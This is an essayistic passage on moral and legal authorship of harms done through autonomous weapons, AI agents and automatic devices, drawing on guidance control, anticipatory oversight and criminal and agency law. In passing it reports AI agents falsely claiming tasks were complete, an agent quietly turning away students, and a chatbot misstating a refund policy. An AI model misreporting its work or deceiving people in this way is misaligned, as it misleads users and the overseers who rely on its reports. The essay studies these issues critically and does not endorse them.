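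This has much to recommend it as a policy, because someone who will be punished for a weapon's mistakes has a strong reason to test it first. But does signing make the official the author of the bombing, or only the person who is punished for it?

In their proposal, the same person signs the agreement and decides to use the weapons, but we can separate these acts to see what each contributes. Suppose that a retired admiral signs out of patriotism and has no say in whether the weapons fly. A serving general, who has signed nothing, then sends them out, and they bomb the surrendering soldiers. The admiral has agreed to go to prison, and perhaps he must keep his word. But nobody would say that he bombed anyone, and there would be no point in asking him why the soldiers died. We would ask the general. So whatever authorship there is comes from the decision to use the weapons, and the signature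 adds an obligation to accept punishment.

Credit shows this even more clearly. If one of the weapons shielded a school from gunfire, the admiral could receive a medal, but he wouldn't have saved the children. He is in the same position as Hobbes's surety, who answers for what someone else does.

Champagne and Tonkens more or less accept this. They consider the objection that responsibility requires causal authorship of an action, or at least some real link to it, and answer that it might be wise to drop this requirement in automated warfare. That is reasonable as a view about who should bear the consequences, but it is harder to reconcile with their statement that punishment should go only to those who deserve it. If a man agrees to serve his brother's sentence for theft, the court may be able to imprison him, but his consent doesn't make him deserve it.

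A signature can still matter to authorship when the signer does decide, because it is evidence of what she knew when she took the risk. A general who signs a blank cheque has acknowledged that the weapons might do anything. If she then uses them, she can't claim that an atrocity was outside what she had considered, just as the reviewer who accepted one wrong deletion in a thousand couldn't disown an error of that kind.

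### Guidance control

Matthias took from Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) the idea that responsibility requires control, but their theory is less demanding than his version of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a fuller account of the theory and try to extend it to machines.

According to Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if they have guidance control over it. This requires that the process that led to the action was their own and was moderately responsive to reasons.

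A process is responsive to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and would act on them. An agoraphobic man who sees someone hurt in the street may fully accept that he ought to help and still be unable to go outside. His decisions about going outside don't respond to reasons well enough for us to hold him responsible for staying in. We imagine other circumstances only to learn what the actual process is like, so the person needn't have been able to bring them about. This is why guidance control, unlike Matthias's version, doesn't require a real choice among alternatives.

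A process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those effects, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. People who act as a result of brainwashing or subliminal persuasion don't meet this condition. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does, and she can't blame the coin because she knows that the result is random.

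Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the process behind an action may include machines as well as a brain. If so, we can ask whether a whole system of people and devices responds to reasons, and whose it is. They turn these questions into two conditions for meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is one proposal among several.

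Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch what you think is the end of a tennis final and conclude that Federer has won. The broadcaster was showing last year's match because of rain, but Federer later wins this year's final too. Your belief is true, but you don't know it, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. Similarly, a weapon tracks the presence of children near a target only if it would detect them when they were there and would not report them when they weren't. It must also act on this information as its commander's moral reasons require.

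The tracing condition requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light goes on doesn't meet this condition, even though the system can't act without them.

### The conditions in the three cases

The table applies both conditions to the cases. The last column gives the verdict on authorship that the arguments so far support.

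| Case | Tracking | Tracing | Author of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the trap | No. The gun would fire at a neighbour, or after the owner had changed his mind. | Yes. The owner understands the gun and knows that its effects are down to him. | The owner |
| B: honest seller | No. She wanted a fair sale, and the program hid the damp. | In part. She knows that it writes to strangers, but not how it treats bad news. | Nobody |
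| B: evasive seller | No. The reply suits her, but it would have been the same if she had privately decided to be honest. | Largely. She expects it to leave out the damp and relies on this. | The seller |
| C: the careless reviewer | No. He would have clicked whatever the request said. | In part. He knows that checking is his job, but not what he is deleting. | The reviewer, for letting the request through |

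Tracking fails in every row, yet the moral author differs from row to row. The gun is the clearest example. It can't tell a burglar from a neighbour, so it is far from being under meaningful human control, yet the owner is plainly the author of the shooting. Like the woman who tosses the coin, he knew that the device did not respond to reasons and used it anyway. It would be perverse if he could escape authorship by choosing a cruder gun.

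Case C shows why we have to include people in the system. The software tracked the reviewer's clicks perfectly, deleting the records when he approved and not otherwise. In the morning, when he opened the files and looked for other copies, his clicks also tracked the company's reasons for keeping its only copies, but in the afternoon they didn't. Both approvals went through the same software, so an engineer who tested only the software would find nothing wrong in the afternoon.

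Tracing comes closer to authorship, perhaps because it depends on what someone understood, but it still isn't enough. An expert who supplies a seller with a program may understand it completely and accept her responsibility for it without being the author of every lie it later helps a customer tell.

This counts against anyone who infers that because a system was out of human control, its effects were nobody's deed. It does not count against the conditions as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended them, as requirements for designers. They wanted systems that would avoid unreasonable risks and leave someone responsible, and a gun on a string should fail that test. They also say that meaningful human control does not protect against an evil controller.

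### Whose reasons should a system track?

A more serious difficulty for the theory is that tracking needs a definite set of reasons, and there may not be one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say in a note that we can't settle in advance which people's reasons matter, and that we must look at the system, the chain of command and the circumstances in each case.

In case B, the program could respond to the reasons of several parties. The seller has a reason to want a high price, and an honest seller also has a reason to be candid. The buyer has a reason to want to know about the damp, and the firm that supplies the program has a reason to avoid complaints. A reply that responds well to one of these reasons may respond badly to the others. The seller who never thought about the buyer also has no view about disclosure for the program to follow, so there may be no fact about what her reasons required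 for anyone to discover.

Even one person's reasons can conflict. Baum and colleagues use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car may slow, merge and give way correctly but still fail to follow its owner's general plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The program in case B was good at the proximal task of writing a reply that would keep the buyer interested, but it failed if the honest seller's distal reasons are the ones that count.

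One might answer that a system should track good reasons, whoever has them. Veluwenkamp argues for something like this, on the grounds that what people have reason to do matters, not merely what happens to move them. But he also sees a problem, which Baum and colleagues discuss. If a reason applies to everyone, a system that responds to it isn't responding to anyone in particular. Suppose the evasive seller's program had told the buyer about the damp, although the seller hoped it wouldn't. It would have tracked a good reason, but nobody would give the seller credit for the honesty.

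Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. A supervisor has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, whether or not she feels like it. This makes the reasons hers, though not everyone in her position would rank them the same way. This account works less well for someone selling her only flat, because a seller's role has few settled duties. In a country where buyers must look out for themselves, her role may not include a duty to mention damp.

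### Deciding before the agent acts

If nobody can check each step an agent takes, the important decisions may be the ones people make before it starts. This was already disputed for weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Roorda thought careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures could preserve human control, while Asaro insisted on a human decision shortly before every attack.

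Baum and colleagues partly agree with Roorda about AI agents. Their example is a professor whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would have no reason to use an agent if she approved each message, but she would miss a good deal if she only read summaries. Over a week, the agent might decline several meetings, each for a sensible reason, but mostly with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about her students and would be dismayed, but no single refusal would have shown her the pattern.

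They recommend "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the professor writes a "normative agenda", which sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Afterwards she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. She can still intervene while the agent is working, but mainly at points the agenda specifies.

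If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, we should ask whether the professor's agenda protected confidential work as well as her position required, and whether she checked the results often enough. There is no use asking whether she foresaw that message, because she gave up control over individual messages when she delegated them. If the agenda was careless, she is at fault. If it was sound and the system failed to follow it, the provider must also answer for the mistake.

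The seller's instruction in case B, "Get the best price", was a very poor agenda. It stated a purpose but included no limits, no other considerations and no occasions on which the program should consult her. She could have added that it must either answer questions about the flat's condition fully or refer them to her. If it had then hidden the damp anyway, she would have had a much better answer for the buyer. The company in case C could have let routine deletions through automatically, sent the reviewer only those that would destroy a last copy, and given him time to read them. He would then have had a fair chance of meeting the conditions for full agency.

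This can go wrong in obvious ways. Baum and colleagues warn that agendas and inspection records can satisfy a regulator without affecting what the agent does. An employer may also dictate much of what goes into an agenda. And writing one is pointless if the agent doesn't follow it. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. They conclude that people should not yet use a high-risk system if it can't be made to follow an agenda reliably.

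Writing an agenda also doesn't make someone the author of everything the agent does under it. Baum and colleagues claim only that she must answer for it. The professor was not the author of the first week's refusals, because she hadn't decided to neglect her students and the neglect didn't express what she cared about. But if she reads the log on Friday, sees how many students the agent has turned away, and leaves the agenda unchanged because the quiet week suited her, she becomes the author of the refusals from Monday on.

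## What criminal law says about acting through people and devices

For centuries, courts have had to decide whose act a harm was when one person set it in motion and another person or a device completed it. Some defendants, like the owner in case A, rigged guns to doors, while others used a child, a hired thief or an army. These decisions deserve attention because judges made them about real people after hearing both sides, and later judges could reject the ones that seemed wrong.

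The rules of criminal law are evidence about authorship but not proof of it, because a court also has to consider how its rule will affect everyone else. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asks why English and American law generally convicts people of helping with a crime only if they meant to help. One reason is that those who didn't mean to help are less to blame. Another is policy, since people could hardly go about their business if they had to worry about every crime someone might commit with their help. Kadish thinks the main influence is an ethic of individualism, under which people are seldom responsible for what others do. He considers this ethic deeply ingrained but morally questionable.

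### The free act of another person

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré (1985) write that when one person creates a situation and a second freely and deliberately exploits it, knowing what he is doing, the law normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility for the result, unless the two are acting together.

The House of Lords applied this idea strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a man asked Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to the man, who injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) quotes the Lords' ruling that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies from it.

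The word "informed" caused years of difficulty in Field's own case. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative. The prosecution said Field had drunk the whisky with him, intending him to die. Field said he had only left the bottle out as a temptation. Either way, Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and chose to drink it. The trial judge told the jury that this choice was informed only if Farquhar also knew that Field meant the drink to kill him, and in 2019 the jury convicted Field of murder.

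In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld Field's conviction. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a friend has promised to rescue him, when the friend secretly means to let him drown. In April 2026 different judges in the same court quashed the conviction, holding that Field's secret intention did not change what Farquhar was doing when he drank (Court of Appeal, 2026). The Supreme Court later agreed that the directions to the jury were wrong, and Field will face a retrial. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* quotes Lord Leggatt's explanation that a large amount of whisky is no more likely to kill because someone else intends it to. The swimmer, by contrast, is mistaken about the danger itself, because nobody will rescue him.

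Many people would still say that a man who plies a friend with whisky hoping to kill him, and succeeds, is an author of the death. The legal test determines only whether the drinker's decision was good enough to count as the sole cause in law.

The same distinction applies to case C. Suppose a resentful colleague wants to destroy the company's only copies of some records and submits the deletion request himself. If he labels them "duplicates", the reviewer who approves the request is mistaken about what he is deleting. If the label is accurate and the colleague hides only his motive, a reviewer who reads it and approves has made an informed decision by the standard in Field's case. A reviewer who doesn't read an accurate label is harder to classify, because he had the information in front of him but didn't take it in.

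### The thief with a drone

Someone who gets another person to commit a crime can be guilty as an accomplice. Criminal lawyers call the person who commits the crime the principal. This is almost the reverse of agency law, where the principal is the person who has someone else act for them.

*Accomplice Liability* (Capps 2020) compares stealing through a person with stealing through a drone. Alice pays Peter to move Violet's wallet into Alice's purse while Alice distracts Violet. Both are guilty of theft, but on the standard view only Peter committed it, and Alice is guilty because she helped. If Peter programs a drone to take the wallet, he commits the theft even though he never touches the wallet. Capps attributes the difference to a doctrine set out by Kadish in 1985, under which a person has not committed a crime if its result came about through another agent's voluntary action. Alice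 did not commit the theft because Peter took the wallet voluntarily, but a drone does not act voluntarily, so Peter commits the theft when he uses one.

It seems to follow that a person remains the author of an act more fully when they act through a machine than when they act through a willing human. People tend to assume the opposite when they say that the machine did it.

The difference also affects people who took a risk without wanting the harm. Kadish imagines a bedridden man who gives a burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch him some papers. The man knows that the burglar may go back for the money, and he later does. The man was reckless, but he isn't normally guilty of the burglary, because he didn't mean to help with it. Where a person causes harm without anyone else's crime in between, recklessness is often enough for guilt, as in manslaughter.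 So if someone sends out a driverless van knowing that its brakes may fail, and it kills a cyclist, he can't rely on the rule about accomplices, because the van has committed no crime for him to be an accomplice to.

Courts sometimes go much further against people already engaged in a crime together. In *People v. Luparello*, which Kadish discusses, the defendant told his men to get information from someone "at any cost". They failed, and one of them later waited outside the man's home and shot him dead. A California court upheld the defendant's conviction for first-degree murder, reasoning that the killing was a natural consequence of the assault he had encouraged.

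Luparello's instruction is uncomfortably close to "get the best price". But the seller in case B did not set out to commit a crime, and Kadish objects to the rule even for people who did. It lets courts convict people who lacked the state of mind the crime requires, as Luparello did, since he neither intended nor premeditated a killing. The case is good evidence that a court may hold people liable for what follows from an open-ended instruction, but it does little to show that everything that follows is their own deed.

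Capps rejects the standard view and argues that Alice commits theft too. When Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, her critics disputed the word "massacres". Capps knows of nobody who seriously argued that the bombings were massacres but that only the pilots had committed them. If he is right, a person who sends a willing human remains an author of the act, so using a machine differs less from hiring someone than it first appeared. Peter is the only thief on both views if he uses the drone, but on Capps's view Alice is also a thief if she hires Peter.

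### People who don't know what they are doing

The law can also hold a person responsible for an act that another human carries out, just as it would if a drone had carried it out. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the federal criminal code by the Australian Attorney-General's Department, illustrates this with *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder.

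The mother had asked the nurse to give the baby the dose, but the boy happened to give it instead. The baby still died from the poison the mother had supplied, much as she had intended, so it made no difference who gave it. It would hardly be a better defence for the evasive seller to say she hadn't known which message would leave out the damp.

In the older *Vaux's case* (1592), a man gave someone poison, pretending it was a fertility drug, and the victim drank it while the man was away and died. Lanham, in *Accomplices, Principals and Causation*, reports that the court held the man guilty of murder. The victim drank voluntarily, as Farquhar did, but didn't know what was in the cup.

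Innocent agents can be intelligent adults using careful judgement. Lanham describes a man who forces a witness to give false evidence in a capital trial, so that an innocent person is executed. If the threats excuse the witness, the man could be guilty of murder through a series of innocent agents: the witness, the judge, the jury and the executioner. The judge and jurors weigh the evidence and are free to disbelieve it, but they become his instruments because they don't know it is false. An AI agent may likewise be an instrument even if it compares several ways of reaching a goal and chooses among them.

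Under the Australian rule, a person who procures an act is liable only if they have the guilty state of mind for every element of the offence and the act would have been an offence if they had done it themselves. Someone who isn't a federal official therefore can't commit an offence reserved for officials by forcing an official to act. The second condition concerns legal status and has little bearing on who authored the act.

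The first limit separates the sellers in case B. If concealing the damp were a crime that required an intention to deceive, the evasive seller would have that intention and the program would carry it out, but the honest seller would lack it and the program couldn't supply it for her. A program isn't strictly an innocent agent under the Australian rule, which refers to the conduct of another person, but the law doesn't need a special doctrine for programs any more than it does for rifles.

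### Guns without their owners

Courts dealt with automatic devices long before there were drones. English landowners used spring guns, which fire when someone touches a wire, against poachers and thieves. In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood couldn't sue after accidentally setting one off. In 1827, after a public outcry, Parliament made it an offence to set such a gun with intent to cause grievous injury, though it allowed them inside houses at night.

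According to Quimbee's summary of *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), Holbrook set a spring gun in his tulip garden after a theft and put up no notice. Bird went in to catch an escaped pea fowl, and the gun badly wounded him. The court found for Bird. Burrough, one of the judges, observed that if Holbrook had been there, he could not lawfully even have detained Bird, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

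The defendants in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Edward and Bertha Briney, owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict. It quoted an earlier US Supreme Court ruling that the injury a defendant causes with a spring gun is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it".

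One judge dissented, partly because the jury had never had to decide whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone. Edward testified that he didn't intend to injure anybody, which would matter a great deal to authorship if true, but he couldn't explain why he had loaded the gun and set it to hit a person. *Bird* and *Katko* were also civil cases. The owners had to pay for the injuries, but that alone is weak evidence that the shootings were their own acts.

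The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) is better evidence, because the owner was on trial for a violent crime. After some of his tools were stolen, Don Ceballos found marks on his garage door where someone had tried to force it. He mounted a loaded pistol inside and connected it to the door with a wire. Two days later, a sixteen-year-old called Stephen forced the lock and pulled the door open, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. The law defined assault as an attempt to commit a violent injury, so the jury found that Ceballos had attempted to injure someone violently, although he was away from home when the pistol fired.

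Ceballos's main argument was that he could lawfully have shot a burglar in person, so he could lawfully do it through a device. He didn't argue that the pistol, rather than he, had done the shooting. All the judges rejected his argument, holding that a burglary that endangered nobody couldn't justify deadly force. They also pointed out that a person on the spot may realise that there is no need to shoot, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and might shoot a child, a firefighter or a police officer who opened the door.

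Some other courts would have excused an owner if he could lawfully have shot the intruder in person. The Californian judges refused to adopt this rule in criminal cases because an owner's guilt would then depend on who happened to open his door, although he had done the same thing in either case. Iowa later went further. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a gun that is meant to be triggered by a person and could seriously injure them, even if it never fires.

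In *Ceballos*, a person at the door could have looked at Stephen and held his fire. Ceballos gave up that chance in advance by setting up the pistol, and the court counted this against him. He had chosen a device that could not exercise discretion, so its lack of discretion did not make him less responsible for the shooting. The owner in case A is in the same position, whether a burglar or a neighbour comes through the door. The Supreme Court of Iowa also gives an example of an owner's criminal liability, a Virginia case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe-repair shop.

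If Ceballos had installed a gun that could recognise children and people in uniform and would not fire at them, part of the court's objection would not have applied. Installing it would have been less reckless than installing the pistol, but if it had shot Stephen as intended, the shooting would have been just as much Ceballos's act. If it had mistaken a child for an adult and fired, he would have had much the same defence as the officer who tested his weapon for years, provided he had tested the gun as carefully.

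### Commanders and replaceable killers

Adolf Eichmann helped to run the Holocaust from a desk, and the people who did the killing knew what they were doing. If the rule about free human acts made them the only perpetrators, he would merely have been an accomplice.

German law already had a category of indirect perpetrator for someone who commits a crime through another person. *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963* (Czisnik, 2021) describes how the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch suggested in 1946 that the category covered superiors who abused their power to command. He also included informers who denounced people to the Nazi courts, expecting a death sentence. The informer could count on what the court would do, even though the court was not an innocent agent.

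The prosecutors at Nuremberg relied more on the idea of conspiracy, and wanted the tribunal to declare whole organisations criminal. But the judges declined to declare the Reich government criminal because it had held no cabinet meetings after 1937 and so had not acted as a group. Czisnik observes that the lack of meetings was itself a sign of a system built on blind obedience to one leader.

In 1963 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin worked out a fuller theory, in which a commander can be a perpetrator of murder even though the soldier who carries it out is fully responsible. The commander must control an organisation with a strict hierarchy, and its members must be replaceable, so that if one refuses, another will do the job. The organisation must also operate at least partly outside the law, because in a law-abiding organisation a superior who orders a crime can't be sure that subordinates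 will comply rather than follow the law.

German courts later applied the theory to the shootings at the Berlin Wall. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that members of East Germany's National Defence Council had committed killings at the border through the guards. The trial court had convicted them only of instigating or assisting the killings.

The International Criminal Court has also adopted the idea, since its statute recognises that a person can commit a crime through someone else who is criminally responsible. When it first considered the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, its judges suggested that a leader could secure automatic obedience by abducting children and training them brutally, even if the fighters weren't replaceable. The judges at his trial accepted much of the theory but found that his militia had no effective central chain of command, so he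 hadn't controlled it in the required way. They convicted him instead for contributing to a group with a common criminal purpose. In the later trial of Bosco Ntaganda, the judges found that his armed group had functioned as a tool for its leaders, and that orders would be carried out whatever an individual soldier wanted.

Critics of Roxin reply that such a commander only instigates the crime. A border guard could have aimed to miss, and his decision to shoot was as much his own as Peter's decision to take the wallet. He was not a tool, even if another guard would have fired in his place. A hired killer is likewise no less responsible if his customer could have hired someone else.

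This is a good argument that the guard was an author of the killing, but a weaker one that the commander was not, because the commander had decided that people who tried to cross would be shot, while the guard decided only to shoot one person. German law allows the same punishment for an instigator as for a perpetrator, so the courts didn't need Roxin's theory to punish commanders severely. They were choosing between descriptions of what the commanders had done, which makes their choice unusually direct evidence about authorship.

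Roxin's theory therefore weakens the claim that a willing human always replaces the person who sends him as the perpetrator. It weakens the claim about machines much less. The commander counts as a perpetrator because his organisation resembles a machine and will carry out his order whoever is serving in it.

Programs are easier to replace than soldiers. Suppose the evasive seller's first AI agent keeps telling buyers about the damp, so she tries a second and a third until one leaves it out. She commands no organisation, so the comparison with Roxin's commander is only partial. But even if we came to hold AI agents responsible for their own choices, it would be hard to believe that she was not responsible for the concealment too.

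### No agent for wrongdoing

A much older rule in Jewish law seems to be the opposite of Roxin's view. Jewish law lets an agent marry or divorce on another person's behalf, and the agent's act counts as that person's. But the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic legal discussion, holds that there is no agent for wrongdoing. Kiddushin 42b gives the reason as a question: if the master's words conflict with the pupil's, whose should one obey? The agent should have obeyed God rather than the man who sent him, so the wrong is the agent's own. The result resembles Garcia-Godinez's view that nobody can authorise a crime, though the reason is different.

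The rabbis didn't think this left every sender innocent. The same discussion cites a ruling that a man who sends a fire in the hands of a child isn't liable in human courts for the damage it does, but is liable in the judgement of heaven. On the next page, Shammai holds that someone who sends an agent to kill is liable, citing the prophet Nathan, who told King David that David had killed Uriah with the sword of the Ammonites. The rabbis evidently saw that a person can be responsible for a harm even when a court can't punish him for it.

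Tractate Bava Metzia (10b) considers an agent that is not a person. If a stolen animal wanders into a thief's courtyard, the courtyard can acquire it for him, which looks like agency for wrongdoing. Two rabbis explain why the usual rule doesn't protect the thief. Ravina says the rule applies only when the agent is himself bound by the prohibition, and Rav Sama says it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act, neither of which is true of a courtyard.

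The two explanations give different results when a priest, who may not marry a divorced woman, sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth one to him. The priest is liable on Ravina's view because the prohibition doesn't bind the messenger, but he isn't liable on Rav Sama's because the messenger is free to refuse.

The gun in case A is like the courtyard, so on both views the gun's owner is responsible for the shooting. The two views could lead to different conclusions about AI agents. On Ravina's view, a person who sends a program to do wrong remains liable however sophisticated the program becomes, because no commandment binds it. On Rav Sama's view, the person's liability would depend on whether the program can really choose, and its ability to produce a refusal may not be enough.

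*The Long Hand*, a Universitas Scholarium essay on responsibility for AI agents, argues that a human agent can recognise a higher norm and choose it over his instructions, but that the law can't regard a present-day AI system's refusal of a request as a moral choice. The essay therefore treats the system as its user's "long hand", whose acts are the user's own, and says that the English doctrine of innocent agency leads to the same conclusion.

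The two traditions agree less than this suggests. In *R v Michael* an English court treated a child's act as the mother's, whereas the Talmudic ruling on fire leaves the man who used a child to the judgement of heaven. English law also punishes people who send a willing killer. The essay offers its doctrine as a cautious guess until courts rule on AI agents, and it may be a sensible way to decide who should answer for a program's mistakes. But the Talmudic exceptions concern people who use an agent to do wrong, so they don't cover the honest seller, who sent her agent to sell a flat.

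## What the law of signatures, contracts and official decisions requires of the person who approves

Most of what people authorise, such as the sale of a flat, is lawful, so the legal question is usually whether someone's approval was sufficient for the act to take effect, rather than who committed it. A statute, a sale and a refusal of credit can all depend on an approval, and machines now help to produce all three. The law requires a particular person to have actually made the decision for some of these acts, while for others it is enough that the right person started the process.

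### The President's signature

Under the US Constitution, a President who approves a bill signs it. In 2005, the White House asked whether a subordinate could put the President's signature on a bill for him, for example with an autopen, a machine that copies a signature in ink. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005) that a subordinate could do so, but only after the President himself had decided to approve the bill, a decision he cannot delegate.

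The lawyers relied on an old rule about signatures. In 1701 an English Chief Justice held that if a man authorises someone to endorse his name on a bill of exchange, "it is the same as if he had done it himself". Most of the later cases also concerned private business, in which an agent could decide whether to sign as well as write the name. The Office argued that a person who can hand over both the decision and the writing can surely hand over the writing alone. This is less convincing for a President, who can't hand over the decision. In 1855 an Attorney General compared approving a bill to casting a vote in Congress, which nobody can do for someone else.

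The Office had better support in cases where officials made the decision themselves and others wrote their names. In 1824, when illness had left the Secretary of the Treasury unable to write his name in the usual way, Attorney General William Wirt advised that the Secretary could use a stamp, provided he kept it himself and either applied it or had someone apply it in front of him. Wirt assumed that the Secretary could still see the papers, so nobody could pass off one paper as another.

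By 1917 an official no longer had to be present when his signature was applied. The Farm Loan Commissioner could have the government's printers engrave his signature on bonds, as long as the circumstances made it "his own conscious and deliberate act". He also had to satisfy himself that what he was certifying was true.

This was a significant change. A North Carolina court had explained in 1848 that what someone does in my presence, in my name and at my direction is my own act, but that if she does it elsewhere, I am trusting her to follow my directions. The Office thought that a specific authorisation could replace the signer's presence. One authorisation could also cover many documents. In 1954 a Justice Department lawyer suggested that the President sign a single memorandum naming a group of US marshals, after which a machine could put his signature on each marshal's commission.

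Using an autopen therefore no more stops a person from being the author of a decision than using a pump or a rifle does. But the rule concerns who decides, and a person can decide with very little thought. A President who approves a thousand-page bill after a two-minute briefing has made the decision himself, even if he understands the bill no better than the reviewer in case C understood his sixtieth request.

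### The dispute over Biden's autopen

The Washington Examiner's *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides* (2026) describes how the rule became a political issue. In June 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether Joe Biden's aides had used an autopen to conceal his cognitive decline. Biden replied, "I made the decisions during my presidency." In October a Republican-led House committee reported that Biden's staff had exercised presidential powers without authorisation.

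The committee complained that some actions "lack any documentation of whether they were in fact authorized" (quoted in Fox News' *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use despite reports probe fizzled*). It was especially concerned about clemency, including five pardons for members of Biden's family. It asked the Justice Department to consider whether to void any action that Biden had not taken himself.

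Few of those involved object to the autopen itself. Trump has claimed that some of the orders Biden signed by autopen are invalid, but he has also said he uses one for unimportant documents. In *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says*, Rabinowitz and Reid (2026) report that a senior Justice Department official told them he didn't believe "smart people in the room" thought a President couldn't use one for pardons. According to Fox News' *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe despite former president being unlikely to face charges*, the investigators wanted to know whether Biden had personally approved each name on the clemency lists.

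The New York Times reported in July 2025, after interviewing Biden, that for some large groups of clemency recipients he had approved the standards for deciding who qualified but not each name. Neither the 1954 memorandum nor the 2005 opinion settles whether approving a standard is enough, because the memorandum would have listed names and the opinion was about bills.

Biden can be compared to Ludwig's investor, who buys shares through a manager without choosing them. If Biden approved the standards and his aides applied them faithfully, he commuted the sentences of the people who qualified, though he did not decide that any particular prisoner should go free. If an aide had slipped in a friend who didn't qualify, that commutation would have been the aide's doing, even though the autopen would have produced the same signature.

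The missing documents matter more for proof than for authorship. A President who says "yes, do that" in a meeting has made a decision whether or not anyone writes it down. But a later reader can't distinguish an unrecorded decision from one that was never made, which is why a 1926 Justice Department memorandum advised that the record show the President's choice. The law professor Jonathan Turley thought court challenges to the pardons had very little chance, since judges would not presume that aides had conspired to sign without authority.

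Reports conflict on whether the investigation is over. In March 2026 the Washington Examiner's source said that prosecutors had closed it, and the New York Times reported that they had never taken it to a grand jury. Officials told CNN and Fox News that it was still open. They said that Biden was not under investigation and that prosecutors were looking at whether aides had gone beyond what he authorised.

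*Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, August 2026) describes internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had not gone through the department's pardon office. The emails are evidence of haste, but the rule requires only that a decision was made, even if it was made hastily.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

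The President's decision cannot be delegated, but people in ordinary business can delegate decisions as well as signatures, and the law of agency sets out the consequences. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, which US courts often follow, agency arises when the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent then owes her loyalty, reasonable care and obedience to lawful instructions. She must usually reimburse him for what he spends on her behalf, and contracts he makes within his authority bind her.

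An agent's contracts can bind the person he acts for even when he disobeys her. Suppose a shop owner privately tells her manager never to order more than £1,000 of stock at a time. If she has led a supplier to believe that the manager can order what he likes, and he orders £5,000 worth, she has to pay. Lawyers call this apparent authority. She had forbidden the order, but the supplier had no way of knowing that. So even without a machine, a person can be bound by a contract she tried to prevent.

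An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because it can't take on legal duties by agreeing to serve someone, and nobody can sue it for disloyalty. The *Restatement*'s commentary therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. This treatment is simpler than agency but can be harsher for the user. If the shop owner's manager had ordered a yacht, she could have argued that no supplier would reasonably think a shop manager had authority to buy one, and the manager himself might have had to pay. When a program orders the yacht, there is no manager to pursue, and she needs another reason not to be bound by the order.

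A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within ninety days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. The airline later refused the claim.

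Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it fits the honest seller in case B well, because the tribunal found Air Canada careless, not dishonest.

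### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

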